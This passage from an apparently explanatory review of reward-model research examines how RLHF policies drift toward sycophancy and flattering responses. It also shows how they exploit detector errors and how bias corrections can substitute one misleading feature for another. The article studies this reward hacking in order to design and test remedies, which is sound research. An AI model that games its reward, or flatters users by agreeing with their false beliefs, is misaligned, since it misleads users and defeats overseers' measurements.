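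To avoid such extremes, they raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments. A millionfold increase in a pair's probability then adds only about 1.4% to its weight. They also retrained the reward model only after every 100,000 training samples, each time anchoring the KL penalty to the latest policy instead of the original one.

On a summarization task, the full method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.9% to 73.6%, measured by a gold reward model. A separate set of single runs suggests that reweighting was not the main cause of the gain. In those runs, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and moving the KL anchor without retraining the reward model reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The experiments therefore support the full method better than they support reweighting alone.

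Like earlier experiments with a gold reward model, these tests could not show the effect of systematic mistakes by evaluators. If evaluators approved of a bad response that has since become common, this method gives their mistake more weight.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates the reward model at every training step. For each prompt, the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest become the preferred and rejected examples for its next update. Like retraining on an old teacher's labels, these updates add no new judgement of quality.

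R2M still raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. It also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by an AI model, from 72.3% to 78.6%. The activations therefore seem to contain information that helps to predict those labels. A simpler version without the activations, which retrained only the final scoring layer on the reward model's own judgments, raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.0% but lowered the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%.

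A reward model that learns from its own scores can also reinforce its mistakes. If it gives a flattering response the highest score, the next update treats that response as the preferred example. R2M also includes a term that widens the differences between scores. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors cancel out under this term, but a consistent preference for flattery would not. Their evaluations measured overall win rates and accuracy, so they could not show whether a particular kind of bad response had become more common.

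### Does growth correct itself?

Fresh human judgements could correct mistakes that reweighting cannot, though Ackermann and colleagues, who mention them as an alternative, consider them expensive and slow. They would arguably work especially well against failures that training has made common. A sample of 1,000 responses contains about ten examples of a failure that occurs 1% of the time, but about 500 if the rate rises to 50%. Developers are then more likely to notice the problem, and the next reward model has many more examples to learn from. Users noticed the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update within days.

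More examples help only if evaluators can see their flaws. Suppose evaluators who miss the flaw in a bad response prefer it to a good one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a 2-point reward advantage, while those who notice the flaw always prefer the good response. A developer collects enough new comparisons to learn these preferences exactly, then trains a policy from a base share of 1% at β = 3.

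| Chance of noticing the flaw | Bad response wins | Reward advantage of bad response | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | +2.00 | 80.3% |
| 20% | 70% | +0.87 | 12.0% |
| 40% | 53% | +0.11 | 1.4% |
| 60% | 35% | −0.61 | 0.2% |

Fresh labels stop the growth only if evaluators notice the flaw at least 43% of the time, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

Some flaws are also harder to see than others. Suppose evaluators always catch 90% of the bad responses and never catch the other 10%. Even if relabelling eliminates all the visible ones, the hidden ones grow from 0.1% of responses to about 29% at β = 3, so a developer could see the known problem disappear while another grew.

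Experiments with human evaluators suggest that people can become worse at detecting errors as a model is trained. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, people approved far more of the wrong programs after RLHF, so new judgments from them would have been less reliable than before. Ratings given after the outcome, as in the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, help because they add information about quality.

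### Penalizing the behaviour directly

When a developer can recognize a bad behaviour, subtracting a penalty from its reward may be simpler than relabelling. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops optimization from making sycophancy more common. Let A(x, y) equal 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

r(x, y) − λ*(x) · A(x, y), where λ*(x) = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m¹/m⁰)}.

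Here m¹ and m⁰ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and other responses, as in the odds formula. When the multiplier m¹/m⁰ exceeds 1, the penalty cancels it, so the share of sycophantic responses stays at its base level. Among policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

If every agreeing response has the same 2-point advantage, the required penalty λ* is 2 at any level of optimization β. If the advantage varies within the group, λ* depends on β. In the earlier example of clumsy and convincing bad responses, λ* is 0 at β = 1, 0.71 at β = 2 and 1.47 at β = 3. If a developer chose the penalty at β = 2 and then trained at β = 3, the bad responses' share would grow from 1% to 8.8%.

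Even the correct penalty controls only the group's share. It lowers every member's score by the same amount, so their relative probabilities are the same as without it. In this example, bad responses would still make up 1% of the total at β = 3, but 99.9% of them would be convincing, compared with 1% before training. Convincing bad responses would therefore be about 100 times as common as before.

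The penalty also depends on a detector that can recognize agreement and on knowing which users hold false beliefs. Suppose all sycophantic responses have the original 2-point advantage, and the detector misses 5% of them. With a base share of 1% and a penalty of 2, training at β = 3 raises the actual share to 17.6%. But the share detected falls from 0.95% to 0.8%, so sycophancy would appear to have decreased slightly.

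Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can be hard to detect when it is implicit or takes the form of selective framing, and that a policy optimized against a detector can exploit its mistakes. The filters that Williams and colleagues tried on simulated users had a similar weakness. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they left tests of their own minimal penalty to future work.

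### Optimizing for the worst plausible reward

Developers cannot penalize a failure they do not know about. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation ρ with the learned reward under the base policy, and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across these rewards. This resembles group DRO, which optimizes for the worst group, except that the uncertainty is about the reward.

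With the learned reward rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the quantity to maximize is

ρ · E_π[r] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π[r]²).

E_π[r] is the new policy's average learned reward, and χ² is the new policy's divergence from the base policy. If the true reward has the assumed correlation, this quantity is a lower bound on the policy's true improvement, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The bound holds only for policies whose responses the base policy can also produce.

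The assumption barely restricts rare groups, because the correlation depends mostly on common responses. Suppose a group with a 1% share scores 2 standard deviations above average, and a policy raises its share to 50% without otherwise changing the mix. The average learned reward rises by 0.99, but χ² is about 24. With ρ = 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is −1.2 standard deviations, so the policy could be much worse than the base policy. Only a correlation above about 0.98 would guarantee any improvement.

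This remedy accounts for the moving share, unlike most remedies designed for fixed data. But it discourages rare excellent responses as strongly as rare bad ones with the same scores. The developer also has to choose ρ without knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng searched over several values and used 0.4 for their RLHF test.

In simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring and a tomato garden, and in RLHF, the method did better than an earlier one under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true reward. The worst-case result is partly expected, since the method optimizes for that case.

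Measuring χ² requires a separate network that estimates how much more often the new policy does something than the base policy did. When the researchers trained this network more thoroughly, policies less often entered situations the base policy had never encountered. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the network detected no such situations, but the researchers warn that it may have missed rare events. They excluded these situations from the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately. The method therefore depends on detecting rare behaviour, much as a direct penalty does.

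### When removing one bias strengthens another

Misleading features are often correlated with each other, so suppressing one can make a policy rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this for a common remedy, a penalty on long responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning against an open reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times.

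| Average result | No penalty | Penalty of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but wrong answers on TriviaQA rose from 44% to 59% and the model became more confident. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes.

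Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models tend to score lower than confidence. That plausibly explains why confidence rose, but the experiment does not establish why accuracy fell. Shorter answers may have left the model less room to work out or qualify a fact, which could have lowered accuracy even if confidence had not changed.

It may be hard to predict which feature takes over. Eight models gave 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. That suggests a length penalty could also encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

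### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the substitution

Many corrections estimate how strongly the reward depends on a feature in a test dataset, then subtract that contribution. The correction passes a test on the same data by construction, because the corrected reward no longer depends on the feature there and its measured dependence on other features is unchanged. Correlations can differ in the policy's own responses, so the corrected reward may still favour the feature in those responses, or favour another one more strongly.

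Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original.

| True quality | No other misleading feature changes | Another misleading feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

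No score calculated on a fixed test distribution can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every test response. The proof uses four base policies with the same reward, correction and test data, so any such score has the same value in all four cases, but training leads to four different outcomes.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose length, confidence and quality follow a joint normal distribution under the base policy, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If length has weight w, removing it changes the ideal policy's average of any of the three by

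−β · w · (covariance of that quantity with length under the base policy).

Let βw = 1 and let length have a variance of 1, so the correction always shortens responses by one unit.

| Covariance of confidence with length | Covariance of quality with length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
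| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

A separate test dataset contains no information about these covariances, so it cannot show which outcome will follow.

The theorem is less restrictive if the test responses come from the base policy itself. If their true quality is also known, the covariance formula by Shapira and colleagues would in principle predict how the ideal policy behaves. But predicting this for rare groups would require an enormous sample. If one response in a million belongs to a group, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any from that group.

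Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the reward. Doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. For the group with a 1% base share and a 2-point advantage, that would raise its share at β = 1 from 6.9% to 35.5%. Corrections often change the reward's scale, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting that scale.

They also tested two published length corrections on five reward models. One reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas optimization compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter responses, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before, regardless of direction. With best-of-N, win rates fell in two cases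 and rose in two others, and accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points in one case. PRISM's correlation penalty also pools responses to different prompts, so its near-zero correlations could hide a similar problem.

### Testing on the policy's own responses

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can distinguish the outcomes by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then measuring true quality and every relevant misleading feature in both policies' responses. The proof is short because these measurements define the categories. In practice, they are hard to obtain, since the developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of misleading features.

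They advise running best-of-N or a short period of reinforcement learning with at least two different base policies, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. Such a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. It also compares averages, which can hide a change in rare cases. For example, a policy that becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right may have the same average confidence as before.

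Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve reported better quality in a policy's responses but did not report the other features needed to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy's responses were, although length corrections are likely to change this. The survey shows that the published tests cannot distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. It does not show that the methods fail, and some may work well.
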